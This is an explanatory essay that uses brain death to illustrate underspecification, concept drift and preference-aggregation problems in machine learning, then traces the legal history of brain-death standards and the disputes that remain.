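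A real training program would still return one rule. A simple model might give each sign a weight, add the weights of the lost signs and subtract those of the signs still present, with a positive total meaning "dead". Developers usually add a small penalty on large weights. In a record with equal numbers of living and dead patients, where the three signs always match, this penalty makes the weights equal. The brain-dead patient has lost two signs and kept one, so the model outputs "dead". If the hospital had instead recorded circulation in three columns, as pulse, blood pressure and heart sounds, the new model would fit the record just as well. But the same patient would then have three signs present and two lost, and the model would output "alive". The model's answer for this patient therefore depends on how many columns the hospital used to record circulation.

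In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified when it could return many different predictors with about the same expected loss on data like its training data. The usual check is to hold back some of the data at random and test the model on it. All 64 rules would score perfectly on held-back records from before ventilators, so this test can't distinguish among them. D'Amour and colleagues retrained models while changing only arbitrary details, such as the random seed that sets a network's starting values. The retrained models did equally well on ordinary tests but differed on tests of particular behaviors, in areas including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

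They distinguish this from a fault in which a model scores better by learning the wrong rule. In one case they cite, a system for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous. A model that ignored the ink would have scored worse. In the hospital example, neither the heart standard nor the brain standard would give a model a better score than the other.

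One label for a brain-dead patient on a ventilator would eliminate 32 of the 64 rules, while another million records of the old kind would eliminate none. D'Amour and colleagues' special tests can help by showing which patients need a label, though people still have to supply it.

### Labels that change over time

Let P_t(x) be how often cases of type x occur at time t, and P_t(y|x) the share of people at that time who give such a case the label y. *Frouros* (2022), which describes a software library for detecting drift, defines concept drift between times t and t + w as

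P_t(y|x) ≠ P_{t+w}(y|x).

Data drift is a change in P(x), the distribution of cases. A hospital that buys its first ventilators will experience data drift because it begins to treat a new kind of patient. If its doctors first call some of those patients alive and later call the same kind of patient dead, that is concept drift. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) uses the term "pure covariate drift" when the cases change but the labels for each type of case stay the same. Under pure covariate drift, the old labels remain good evidence, and the developer mainly needs labels for the new cases. After concept drift, some old labels reflect answers that people no longer give.

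The definition also covers changes in who is answering. In the earlier example, the share answering "dead" fell from 81 to 73 percent when the mix of groups changed. This counts as concept drift under the formula, even though nobody had changed their mind. Retraining on recent labels would correct the model's estimate, but a historian would be wrong to read the drop as a change in moral opinion.

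Suppose the mix of cases stays fixed and each case has one accepted label. If a model gets a fraction ε of cases wrong by the old labels, and the labels change on a fraction δ of cases, then its error by the new labels is at most ε + δ. This is because any case it gets wrong by the new labels is either one it already got wrong or one whose label changed. For example, if a model has 2 percent error and the labels change on 1 percent of cases, its new error is at most 3 percent.

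If the mix of cases changes too, the bound needs another term. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a general version, here with S for the old period and T for the new one:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d(D_S, D_T) + min{E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T|}.

Here h is the model, and ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are its errors in the old and new periods. The term d(D_S, D_T) measures how much the mix of cases has changed. The last term is the average difference between the old labels f_S and the new labels f_T, taken over the old cases or the new ones, whichever gives the smaller number.

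These bounds concern averages, so they can hide rare cases, as the average errors in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem do. If one patient in a thousand is brain-dead and doctors relabel all of those patients, δ is only 0.001. But a model that had learned the old labels perfectly would get every brain-dead patient wrong.

Majority labels also distort the timing of a change. If support for "dead" fell from 95 to 55 percent, the majority label would stay the same, but a further fall to 49 percent would look like a complete reversal. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) criticizes existing theory for assuming one fixed label per case, and treats labels as probabilities instead. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) had defended the fixed-label assumption on the practical ground that nobody knows the true probabilities, so nobody can compute a bound that depends on them.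 That defense is reasonable when each case has only one label, but weaker where pollsters have put the same question to many people.

Old labels also become less useful when opinion changes faster. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (2015) shows that the bounds on error are larger for concepts that change faster. Suppose the share answering "dead" has risen by two percentage points a year and is now 81 percent. A developer who pools twenty annual surveys of equal size will get 62 percent, and making every survey ten times larger won't change that. Using only this year's survey removes the bias but increases random error.

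### What comparisons between answers reward

Preference-based training usually uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each reply a score r and predicts that people will prefer reply a to reply b with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))). The model assumes that everyone's choices reflect the same set of scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what happens when choices also depend on hidden context. Hidden context is anything that influences a rater but is not an input to the scoring model, such as the rater's religion or the standard the rater had in mind.

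They proved that the fitted scores then rank the replies by Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. A reply's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives. When the model fits as well as it can and raters have compared every pair equally often, each reply's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. Raising a reply's score raises all its predicted wins, so replies with more total wins must have higher scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equality between predicted and actual wins to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's work on ranking players in tournaments.

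The example below returns to the daughter who asks whether her father, who is brain-dead and on a ventilator, is dead. The ratings come from a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues, and the replies are added here for illustration.

| Reply | 60% of raters | 30% of raters | 10% of raters | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Yes, he has died" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| B: "The law counts him as dead" | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
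| C: "Please ask his doctor" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

Each rater picks the reply they rate higher. Reply A beats B with 60 percent of raters and beats C with 60 percent, while B beats C with 90 percent. Counting a reply as winning half the time against itself, the Borda counts are:

- A: (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.57
- B: (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 = 0.60
- C: (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.33

So B gets the highest score, even though A has the highest average rating and beats both B and C. The best-fitting scores are about 1.03 for A, 1.17 for B and 0 for C. They imply that people prefer A to B 46 percent of the time, when the true figure is 60 percent, and more data would not correct this. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known weakness of Borda's rule, which can reject an option that beats every other option head-to-head.

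Reply B wins because it does well against C. Without C, raters would have compared only A and B, and A would have won. Halpern and colleagues describe a related problem, in which adding near-copies of a reply can change the other replies' scores. The rule also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60 percent who like A pretended to prefer C to B, B's count would drop to 0.40 and A would come first.

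Developers can change the voting rule without intending to. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores, which ranks replies by how many of these votes they win and would put Reply A first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result that training also produces rankings that agree with pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) match different loss functions to different voting rules and argue that developers should choose among them openly. For a question like the daughter's, that choice can determine whether a chatbot answers plainly or cautiously.

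Even unlimited comparisons also can't always identify which of two replies has the higher average rating, and no voting rule removes this limit. Suppose everyone in two populations rates one reply 0. In the first population, half the raters give the other reply 3 and half give it −1, for an average of 1. In the second, half give it 1 and half give it −3, for an average of −1. Both populations split evenly between the two replies, so their comparisons look identical, although the second reply is better on average in the first population and worse in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this example to prove the limit.

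Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each reply a range of possible scores. In one version, these scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The predicted chance that reply a beats reply b is Φ((μ_a − μ_b)/√(σ_a² + σ_b²)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A large σ marks a reply whose score depends on hidden differences.

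The researchers tested the method on a dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. They used GPT-3.5 to relabel half of the comparisons by the opposite standard, so that a model couldn't infer the standard from the request. The method detected the mixture, with the visible text explaining 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. They then used 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. An ordinary scoring model scored the harmful reply higher in 25.1 percent of pairs, and the two distributional versions initially did worse, at 30.5 and 32.1 percent. When the researchers ranked replies by the bottom 1 percent of each range, the rates fell to 20.3 and 13.4 percent,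 while accuracy on ordinary requests was only about two points below the ordinary model's 68.2 percent.

This ranking works well when the hidden disagreement is about harm, because it penalizes any reply that somebody might strongly object to. It would work less well for the daughter. The worst ratings in the table are 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, so if the method recovered the ratings exactly, the cautious ranking would choose C, which has the lowest average rating and doesn't answer her question.

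### Recent theory on plural preferences

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much average satisfaction a method can lose by learning from comparisons. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a number β describes how reliably people pick the reply they like better. When each person supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

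(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

on some populations, even with unlimited people. At β = 1 this is 1.08, a small loss. At β = 5 it is 2.53, so even the best method might achieve only about 40 percent of the possible average. More reliable choices make the problem worse, because a person who always picks the better reply reveals nothing about how much better it is.

Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It looks for a mix of replies that no other mix beats on average, without using the single scores. In the daughter's case, it would always give reply A. When β is large, standard preference-based training has about twice the minimum distortion or more. Its distortion can grow exponentially with β when developers limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, as they normally do.

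A model that does well on average can still serve a minority badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, designed an algorithm that gives the same guarantee to every group on a list, including groups that overlap, by letting the model answer members of different groups differently. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) doesn't require groups to be named in advance. It uses a set of scoring models whose combined choices match the observed split among raters. It also proves that deciding whether an exact match exists is computationally intractable in general.

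These methods suit a chatbot better than a hospital. A chatbot can explain brain death differently to a physician and to a grieving son, but a transplant surgeon needs a single answer about whether the donor is dead.

### What more data can and cannot fix

More labels of the same kind reduce random error. With 100 labels, the estimate of an 81 percent share has a standard error of about four percentage points. With 10,000 labels, the standard error is about 0.4 points. This added precision may be all a developer needs for patients who resemble those already in the record.

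Other problems call for different data. A developer can record each rater's group and the date of each label, and can seek labels for combinations of signs missing from the data. Asking the same person twice also helps distinguish random answers from fixed opinions. If everyone answered "dead" at random 81 percent of the time, a person's two answers would match only 69 percent of the time, whereas in a population with fixed opinions they would always match. Halpern and colleagues similarly report that, under certain conditions, two preference comparisons per rater are enough to identify the different types of rater, while one is not.

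Asking people to choose among more than two options can reveal divisions that don't show up in pairwise comparisons. Suppose half of a population ranks three replies A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. But nobody in the divided population ranks B first, while a third of people in the other population do. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) proves that measures based only on pairs can't distinguish some populations, and recommends collecting people's top choices from larger sets.

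Developers could also let people decline to choose. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) models a person with several conflicting priorities and finds that forcing that person to choose can distort the data. Allowing "I can't decide" may considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn what the person wants. A rater who thinks a patient's beating heart and lost awareness both matter might give that answer about brain death, but a forced choice would record the rater's indecision as a firm opinion.

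Collecting more labels also doesn't settle whether a developer should aim for common usage, the law or what is right. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that combined preferences may not track what is valuable or morally acceptable. They propose that AI systems follow standards that suit their social role and are negotiated by the people affected. For a system that helps a hospital determine death, such a standard might be the state's statute together with an accepted medical examination. Developers could then use labels to check whether the system applies the standard correctly.

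## How brain death became legal death, 1968 to 1981

In most American states, the legal standard for death is a statute that relies on an accepted medical examination. Doctors, lawyers and legislators worked out this standard between 1968 and 1981, after ventilators had left them with patients they could not classify as alive or dead by the old signs.

### What the ventilator separated

Doctors had argued about death before, but over whether they could reliably detect it, a problem that better skills and instruments could solve. In the 18th century, stories of corpses reviving at their own funerals frightened the public, and in 1740 a physician named Winslow argued that rotting was the only sure sign of death. The fear faded in the 19th century as physicians became more skilled and acquired the stethoscope, according to the President's Commission's *Defining Death* (1981), the report of a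 panel that Congress had asked to study the subject.

No instrument could settle the question that ventilators raised. The lungs fill because the brainstem signals the diaphragm and the muscles between the ribs. If the brainstem fails, breathing stops, and the heart soon stops too for lack of oxygen. But the heart doesn't need signals from the brain to beat, so an intact heart can keep going if a ventilator pushes air into the lungs and doctors manage the patient's blood pressure and body chemistry. The Commission thought this could usually last two to ten days in an adult, but Adriana Smith's body later lasted for months.

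The same machines saved many people who recovered, so hospitals could not stop using them. They also kept alive some patients who neither recovered nor became brain dead. Four to six minutes without blood flow typically damages the cerebral cortex permanently, while the tougher brainstem may survive. After ten to fifteen minutes, the whole brain stops functioning. A short delay in an ambulance could therefore determine whether a patient would breathe unaided for years in a vegetative state or never breathe unaided again. Earlier doctors had rarely needed to distinguish these two conditions, because patients in deep coma soon died of dehydration, pneumonia or their original illness.

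### From "beyond coma" to the Harvard report

The first doctors to describe these patients agreed about their condition but not about what to call it. In 1954 Robert Schwab, a neurologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, examined a patient on a ventilator after a massive brain hemorrhage. The patient had no reflexes, no breathing and no electrical activity on an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records brain activity from the scalp. Schwab and his colleagues concluded that the patient was dead, although the heart was still beating, and turned off the ventilator.

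Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon, the French neurologists who named *coma dépassé* in 1959, saw much the same signs, and all their patients died of cardiac arrest within days. They still hesitated to call the condition death. De Georgia (2014) recounts in *History of brain death as death* that they doubted doctors were entitled to withdraw care based on tests that purportedly located the line between the living and the dead.

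Transplant surgery gave doctors another reason to decide when a patient on a ventilator was dead. Organs deteriorate quickly once circulation stops, so the most suitable donors were people with fatal head injuries whose hearts were still beating on a ventilator. At a London symposium in 1966, the Belgian surgeon Guy Alexandre described five signs he had used to declare such patients dead before removing organs. Some colleagues admired his boldness, and others thought the practice ethically suspect. On December 3, 1967, Christiaan Barnard performed the first human heart transplant in South Africa. A living donor can survive giving a kidney but not a heart, so removing the heart would kill any donor who was not already dead.

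Three months before Barnard's operation, the Harvard anesthesiologist Henry Beecher wrote to his dean about the ethical problems of the "hopelessly unconscious patient". In January 1968 the dean invited a committee that included neurologists, the transplant surgeon Joseph Murray, a lawyer, a historian and an ethicist. The Ad Hoc Committee of the Harvard Medical School published its report, *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), that August. The report gave two reasons for acting: patients whose hearts outlasted their brains were a burden to themselves, their families, hospitals and people waiting for beds, and "obsolete criteria" for death could cause controversy over obtaining organs.

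Most of the report describes tests. The patient must not respond even to intense pain. Doctors must see no movement or breathing for an hour, and no effort to breathe during three minutes off the ventilator. The pupils must be fixed and wide, and the other reflexes absent. A flat EEG should confirm the result where a machine is available. Doctors must repeat all the tests at least 24 hours later, after ruling out low body temperature and sedating drugs, which can produce the same signs.

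The committee wrote much less about why a patient who fails all these tests is dead. It wrote that an organ with no possibility of functioning again is "for all practical purposes dead". This implies only that the brain is dead. A patient whose kidneys are dead can still be alive, so the argument needs another premise about what makes the brain different, and the committee didn't defend one.

The committee's drafts help explain the gap. Schwab, who had pronounced a patient dead on these grounds in 1954, now urged Beecher to concentrate on irreversible coma and not to redefine death. Murray crossed out "irreversible coma" in his copy and wrote "death". Beecher thought that "updating" the moment of death would be legally impossible for the time being. De Georgia concludes that the committee deliberately left the point vague. The report's opening sentence proposes irreversible coma "as a new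 criterion for death", although Truog says in the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard ethicist Robert Truog on why brain death remains controversial* (2018) that the members raised death only in the subtitle. He also says they were confident that they could identify patients who would never wake, and he is right that their evidence supported that claim much better than the claim about death.

The committee advised doctors to declare the patient dead before turning off the ventilator, because otherwise they would be disconnecting someone whom the law still counted as alive. It knew of a 1958 Arkansas case in which a husband had died at the scene of a car crash and his wife had died in the hospital 17 days later without waking. A petitioner argued that the couple had died together, since both had lost the power to will at the same instant. The court refused to hear the evidence and declared that someone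 who is breathing, though unconscious, is not dead. The committee still expected that no new statute would be necessary, because courts treated death as a question of fact and relied on doctors to answer it, so the law could follow once doctors agreed.

### One death or two

Kansas passed the first American statute defining death in 1970, without waiting for the courts. A legislator who was also a physician proposed it, and it passed with little debate. The statute gave two definitions in separate paragraphs. A person was dead if spontaneous breathing and heartbeat were absent and resuscitation seemed hopeless, or if spontaneous brain function was absent and further support seemed bound to fail. Doctors had to pronounce death before removing any vital organ.

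The statute did not explain how its two definitions of death were related. With transplants in the news, it seemed to set one standard for most people and another, easier to meet, for organ donors. In 1972, Capron and Kass responded with a model law that linked the two standards. Doctors would ordinarily check heartbeat and breathing, and would rely on brain function only when machines made those signs impossible to interpret. Capron and Kass also dropped the language about hopelessness because it could blur the difference between a dead patient and a dying one.

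Other organizations then wrote competing models, and states borrowed from several of them. The President's Commission counted 27 states with statutes by 1981.

| Model | Standard for death | Where legislators had adopted it by 1981 |
|---|---|---|
| Kansas, 1970 | Heart and lungs, or brain, in separate definitions | Kansas, Maryland, New Mexico, Virginia |
| Capron and Kass, 1972 | Heart and lungs; brain only when machines hide the usual signs | Seven states, often with changes |
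| American Bar Association, 1975 | Brain only | Five states, some with changes |
| Uniform Brain Death Act, 1978 | Brain only, naming the brainstem | Nevada; West Virginia in part |
| American Medical Association, 1979 | Heart and lungs, or brain, with legal protection for doctors | None |
| Uniform Determination of Death Act | Heart and lungs, or brain | Colorado and Idaho |

Differences in how states worded their statutes affected trials and medical decisions. A Maryland jury deadlocked in a nurse's criminal trial because the statute was ambiguous. In Connecticut, legislators had put the brain standard into the law on organ donation. When doctors found in February 1981 that Melanie Bacchiochi had lost all brain function, her physician was unwilling to disconnect her because she was not a donor and the statute did not clearly cover her. Fred Fabro, who described the case in a state medical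 journal, called her "Dead for transplantation, but not dead otherwise!"

The Commission considered and rejected labels that depend on purpose, which some philosophers, including Blumenthal-Barby, later recommended. Death has consequences for criminal law, inheritance, insurance, marriage and mourning, and the members thought that calling someone dead for one purpose and alive for another would cause confusion. They also refused to let individuals choose their own standard on religious grounds, because other people's rights depend on whether someone is dead. Families' beliefs could still affect what happened after the declaration, such as how long the ventilator stayed on.

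### The Uniform Determination of Death Act

Alexander Capron, who had written the 1972 proposal with Kass, became the Commission's executive director. In May 1980 he met representatives of the bar association, the medical association and the national body that drafts uniform state laws, each of which had its own model law. They agreed on one text to replace all three, and the Commission endorsed it in July 1981.

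Under the Uniform Determination of Death Act (UDDA), a person is dead if they have sustained either "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions" or "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". The act requires doctors to determine death "in accordance with accepted medical standards".

The drafters wrote "individual" because "person" in law can include a corporation. They wrote "is dead" because the older phrase "shall be considered dead" might suggest that the law was treating someone as dead who was alive by a better standard. "Functions" excludes the faint electrical or chemical activity that can continue in scattered cells after an organ has stopped working. "Entire brain" excludes patients like Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman in a vegetative state who was still breathing unaided in 1981, five years after doctors removed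 her ventilator.

The word "irreversible" makes the boundary between life and death depend on what medicine can do. The Commission pointed out that many patients whom doctors had declared dead of heart failure fifty years earlier would not have met the new definition in a modern hospital, where doctors could have restarted their hearts. A model trained on old death records could learn a rule that no longer held, even though nobody had changed the meaning of "dead".

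The Commission kept the heart and lung branch partly because doctors would rarely need the brain standard. Only about 8 percent of the people who died at four hospitals in its survey could have met that standard before their hearts stopped. The Commission also wanted as little change as possible in a matter that touches religious belief. In the same year, according to the BCCLA's *The Canadian Law Reform Commission's Definition of Death*, Canada's law reformers proposed making loss of all brain functions the only standard, with a prolonged absence of spontaneous heartbeat and breathing as evidence of it. Bernat, Culver and Gert wanted the same arrangement in the United States. This design is more consistent if the brain is what matters, but it was less widely adopted. Bernat (2023), in *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act*, notes that Manitoba was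 the only Canadian province to adopt it, whereas a large majority of American states enacted the UDDA with few or no changes.

Legislators deferred to medical standards and so avoided writing into law tests that doctors would soon want to improve. The drafters replaced "reasonable" with "accepted" because a jury might find a practice unreasonable even if nearly all doctors followed it. *Determination of Death by Neurologic Criteria in the United States* (2019) points out that the act does not specify who must accept the standards. The *Guidelines for the Determination of Death*, which accompanied the Commission's report, did not settle this question. Their signatories spoke only as individuals and acknowledged that their practices varied slightly, although all found the guidelines acceptable.

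### The British standard

British doctors reached nearly the same position without a statute. In 1976 the Conference of Medical Royal Colleges, which represents the country's specialist medical bodies, issued a statement on diagnosing brain death, followed in 1979 by a memorandum on diagnosing death. Both concentrated on the brainstem. The reasoning was that the brainstem drives breathing, sustains the capacity for consciousness and carries nearly all the signals between the brain and the body. If it has permanently stopped, the brain as a whole cannot work, so doctors need only test the brainstem at the bedside. The health departments accepted this in a code of practice for transplants.

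American doctors were less sure than British doctors that brainstem tests were sufficient, and endorsed an EEG or a measurement of blood flow to confirm the result where appropriate. The President's Commission also noted that British doctors leaned toward a prognosis that the patient had passed a point of no return, while American doctors aimed to diagnose that every function of the brain had already ceased. But the British memorandum also equated death with the permanent loss of all the brain's functions, so the two countries shared much of their language as well as their tests.

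The standards can conflict when a stroke or injury destroys the brainstem but spares the hemispheres above it. De Georgia explains that a patient with electrical activity remaining in the cortex could be dead in the United Kingdom and alive in the United States. Bernat describes such cases as relatively few and reports that the two standards otherwise produce almost identical results.

### A rationale that many people could accept

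The Harvard committee had not explained why the loss of brain function means that a person is dead. The Commission's explanation was that a living body organizes and regulates itself through the close interaction of heart, lungs and brain. If any of the three stops for good, the others soon stop too, and the organism ceases to exist as a whole, even though some of its cells live on. On this view, breathing and heartbeat are only signs of life. Once a machine produces them, doctors need another "window" on death, which tests of the brain provide.

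Two theories fit this description. In one, life is the integration of all three systems, so losing either circulation or the brain is direct evidence of death. In the other, the brain is the organ that does the integrating, and a stopped heart matters only because the brain will stop too. One legal standard is enough for the second theory, but its supporters could accept two.

The Commission answered two objections. The first was that the liver and skin are also necessary for life, so the brain deserves no special importance. The members admitted that their view was arbitrary "in the sense of representing a choice", but argued that they had good reasons for it, because the brain regulates the other organs and its loss has immediate and devastating effects. The second objection was that a ventilator, drugs and nursing replace the lower brain just as a pump replaces the heart during surgery,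 so a brain-dead patient is dying but not yet dead. The Commission replied that machines replace the muscles of breathing but not the brainstem's many other functions, and that what remains is a group of artificially maintained parts. This reply depends on how much coordination a body can sustain without a brain, and later evidence on that question challenged the reply.

The philosopher Daniel Wikler told the Commission that people might agree on a law without agreeing on the concept of death. He thought that death was the loss of personal identity, but his view was compatible with the brain-death standard. Someone who has lost all brain function has also lost consciousness, so anyone who thinks that permanent unconsciousness is death must agree that a brain-dead patient is dead. Leaders of the anti-abortion movement supported the standard because they hoped that a clear line between the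 dead and the living would protect unconscious patients and reduce the pressure for euthanasia.

Religious witnesses disagreed about whether total loss of brain function was death. Rabbi Moses Tendler accepted that it was, comparing it to decapitation, but Rabbi David Bleich held that under Jewish law a person is not dead until blood flow stops. The Commission conceded that it could not fully reconcile its statute with Bleich's view.

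The agreement was also narrow. The coalition had settled that loss of all brain function was *sufficient* for death, but not whether it was *necessary* in a patient whose heart was beating. Wikler and the Commission both considered a brain-dead patient dead, for example, but they disagreed about whether a patient like Quinlan was alive.

### Discovery or choice

Supporters of the brain standard often describe it as a discovery. In their view, doctors had always been detecting the end of the organism, and ventilators only made a better method necessary. The philosophers Germain Grisez and Joseph Boyle wrote that accepting the definition meant assenting to "a theory which fits the facts", not making a value judgment. The medical history gives them some support. Schwab drew his conclusion in 1954, the year of Murray's first kidney transplant and 13 years before the first heart transplant. French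 researchers independently described the same condition in 1959.

In a 1977 National Institutes of Health study, 187 patients were in a coma, could not breathe on their own and had a flat EEG. All but two went on to cardiac arrest, and the two survivors had drug intoxication, which doctors can rule out. Autopsies in other studies found widespread destruction of the brain. These results are strong evidence that the brain does not recover, but they cannot show that the patients were already dead when doctors tested them, because patients who were still alive but certain to die within days would have produced the same results.

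The claim about what death had always meant is harder to support. Practice before ventilators fits equally well with defining death as the end of circulation or as the end of the organism. When the Kansas Supreme Court considered machines, shortly before the legislature acted, it extended the concept in the opposite direction, requiring all vital functions to cease "even if artificially maintained".

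Several people involved also treated the line as a practical decision. The Harvard committee cited the need for hospital beds and organs, and it recommended a sequence of steps that would protect doctors legally. But practical need does not explain why they went no further, because a standard based on consciousness would have included patients in a vegetative state, which would have freed more beds and might have supplied more organs. The Commission refused to treat a breathing patient as a corpse. It also argued that nobody could reliably test for the loss of consciousness and that the public would reject such a standard if it extended to people with severe dementia.

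Historians disagree about how much transplantation influenced the new definition of death. De Georgia argues that transplantation benefited from the definition but was not its main cause, and cites a letter in which Murray called the dying patient and the need for organs "distinct and unrelated" problems. Murray also asked in the letter whether society could afford to bury usable organs. In the Commission's survey, only six of 36 patients whom doctors declared dead by the brain standard became donors. This is good evidence that hospitals had other uses for the standard by 1980, but weaker evidence about motives in 1968. Other countries that defined death in law usually did so in their rules for transplants.

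The choice reading fits this record better as an account of the label. Doctors discovered a condition, learned to identify it and showed that nobody recovered from it. Legislators then decided that it would count as death, a decision that the facts limited but did not settle. They had to decide because of intensive care and transplantation. The organism rationale made one answer acceptable to people who disagreed about much else, and the statute gave that answer legal force while leaving the examination to doctors. Britain managed without a statute, but both countries depended on doctors to agree about the tests.

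### What a learner could copy from the settlement

A model trained on hospital records from this period could learn the tests fairly well, because doctors applied similar ones whatever they thought death was. It would still need the date of each record, because the standards changed. The Harvard committee expected tendon reflexes to be absent as a rule, but doctors later found that reflexes controlled by the spinal cord often persist or return after the whole brain has stopped working. A model that treated a knee jerk as a sign of life would mislabel some patients as alive who were dead under the later standards.

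The criterion is harder to learn from cases. British and American records would label nearly every patient the same way, so a model would have little basis for telling a brainstem rule from a whole-brain rule. A developer could instead give the model the text of the UDDA or the British code, which states the rule directly.

Labels would reveal even less about the concept, since Wikler, Tendler and the Commission would all have marked the same brain-dead patient "dead". Their written arguments would show a model how their reasons differed, but the Commission had decided that public policy did not require it to choose among the leading concepts. Leaving that choice open becomes a problem when technology allows a body to meet one of the law's two criteria, circulatory or brain, without the other. Surgeons can now restore circulation in the body of a donor who was declared dead because the heart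 had stopped. As Bernat observes, this makes the relationship between the two criteria more important in practice, and the act's drafters did not spell it out in the statute.

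## Where the definition of death remains disputed

The President's Commission defended the brain standard by claiming that a brain-dead body on a ventilator no longer works as an organism. In the 1990s, Alan Shewmon, an American pediatric neurologist who had once defended brain death, checked that claim against patients and concluded that it was false.

### Bodies that outlast the brain

In 1998 Shewmon published a search for patients whose hearts kept beating for at least a week after a diagnosis of brain death. He found about 175. Of the 56 cases with enough detail to analyze, about half lasted more than a month, nearly a third more than two months, and four more than a year. The longest survivor was a boy, T.K., who had lost all brain function to meningitis at age four. He spent most of the next two decades on a ventilator at home, where his body grew, healed wounds and fought off infections.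 After his heart stopped, pathologists found a calcified mass inside the skull with no recognizable brain tissue, which makes a misdiagnosis very unlikely.

Shewmon went looking for long survivors, so these cases don't show how long a typical brain-dead body could last. The older statistics, in which nearly every heart stopped within days, are a poor guide too, because doctors seldom treat a body aggressively once they have declared death. But the Commission's argument depended on a body without a brain being unable to work as a whole, and T.K.'s case alone puts that in doubt.

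Shewmon went further in 2001, noting that some of these bodies could regulate their chemistry, raise a fever against infection, pass through puberty, and carry a fetus. He then compared them with patients whose spinal cords are severed at the top of the neck. These patients can't breathe unaided, and their brains have lost most control over their bodies, but they may be wide awake. Shewmon argued that if an organism died when its brain lost control of the body, these patients would be dead too.

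Bernat, an early defender of the whole-brain standard, answered that an organism needs certain critical functions, such as consciousness and control of breathing and circulation, and that healing or digestion can continue without them. This explains why the awake patient is alive, but it is less clear why wound healing should count for so little in a boy when biologists would count it as a sign of life in other animals.

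In 2008 the President's Council on Bioethics, a later federal panel, largely conceded Shewmon's point and offered a new rationale for treating brain death as death. It argued that a living organism acts on its surroundings to get what it needs, and does so from an inner drive. By this standard, a patient in a vegetative state is alive because she still breathes. A brain-dead patient has neither the drive to breathe nor any awareness, so the ventilator does work that the body no longer attempts. Critics replied that a fetus doesn't breathe either, and that the Council had chosen the two functions that would preserve the existing line between life and death.

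An embryo is alive before it has a brain, which is a problem for any theory that makes the brain necessary for life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several responses. Defenders can hold that what lives and dies is a mind, which an embryo doesn't yet have, or they can limit the definition to humans who have completed normal prenatal development. The second response avoids the counterexample but gives up a single account of what it is for a human organism to be alive.

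In 1981 a federal panel gave its main reason for the brain standard, and in 2008 another panel replaced that reason with a quite different one. Brain-dead patients remained legally dead throughout, and none of this changed what doctors wrote on death certificates.

### The hypothalamus and the word "all"

For brain death, the Uniform Determination of Death Act requires the irreversible loss of "all functions of the entire brain". One part of the brain, the hypothalamus, makes a hormone that causes the kidneys to retain water. Without that hormone, a patient passes large amounts of dilute urine, a condition called diabetes insipidus. In some published series, about half of the patients who met the bedside tests for brain death did not develop this condition, so their hypothalamus was apparently still working.

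The drafters used the word "functions" to exclude faint activity in scattered cells, but the release of vasopressin is hard to dismiss on that ground. The hypothalamus uses this hormone to adjust the kidneys in response to the concentration of the blood, which is the kind of regulation that the Commission thought made the brain special. The bedside tests for brain death do not check whether this regulation continues.

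Some defenders say the hormone may be left over from before the injury, but that could explain only a day or two of normal urine, not weeks. Bernat argues that hormone release isn't a critical function, so losing it isn't necessary for death. This is philosophically reasonable, since whether someone is alive doesn't seem to depend on which gland still works, but it fits the statute poorly because legislators enacted the word "all". A third answer relies on the act's requirement that doctors follow accepted medical standards. If the accepted examination has never included the hypothalamus, perhaps the law never required the hypothalamus to stop working.

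In October 2023, neurologists, pediatricians and intensive-care doctors issued a consensus guideline that openly took a side in this dispute. It allows doctors to declare brain death despite evidence that the brain is still releasing hormones. The guideline also unified the rules for adults and children, dropped the EEG as a confirmatory test, and defined brain death by permanent coma, absent brainstem reflexes and an inability to breathe when carbon dioxide builds up in the blood. Its panel reached these recommendations by structured voting because strong studies were scarce. Hormone release is still a brain function, although a vote can establish what experts accept, which is what the act requires.

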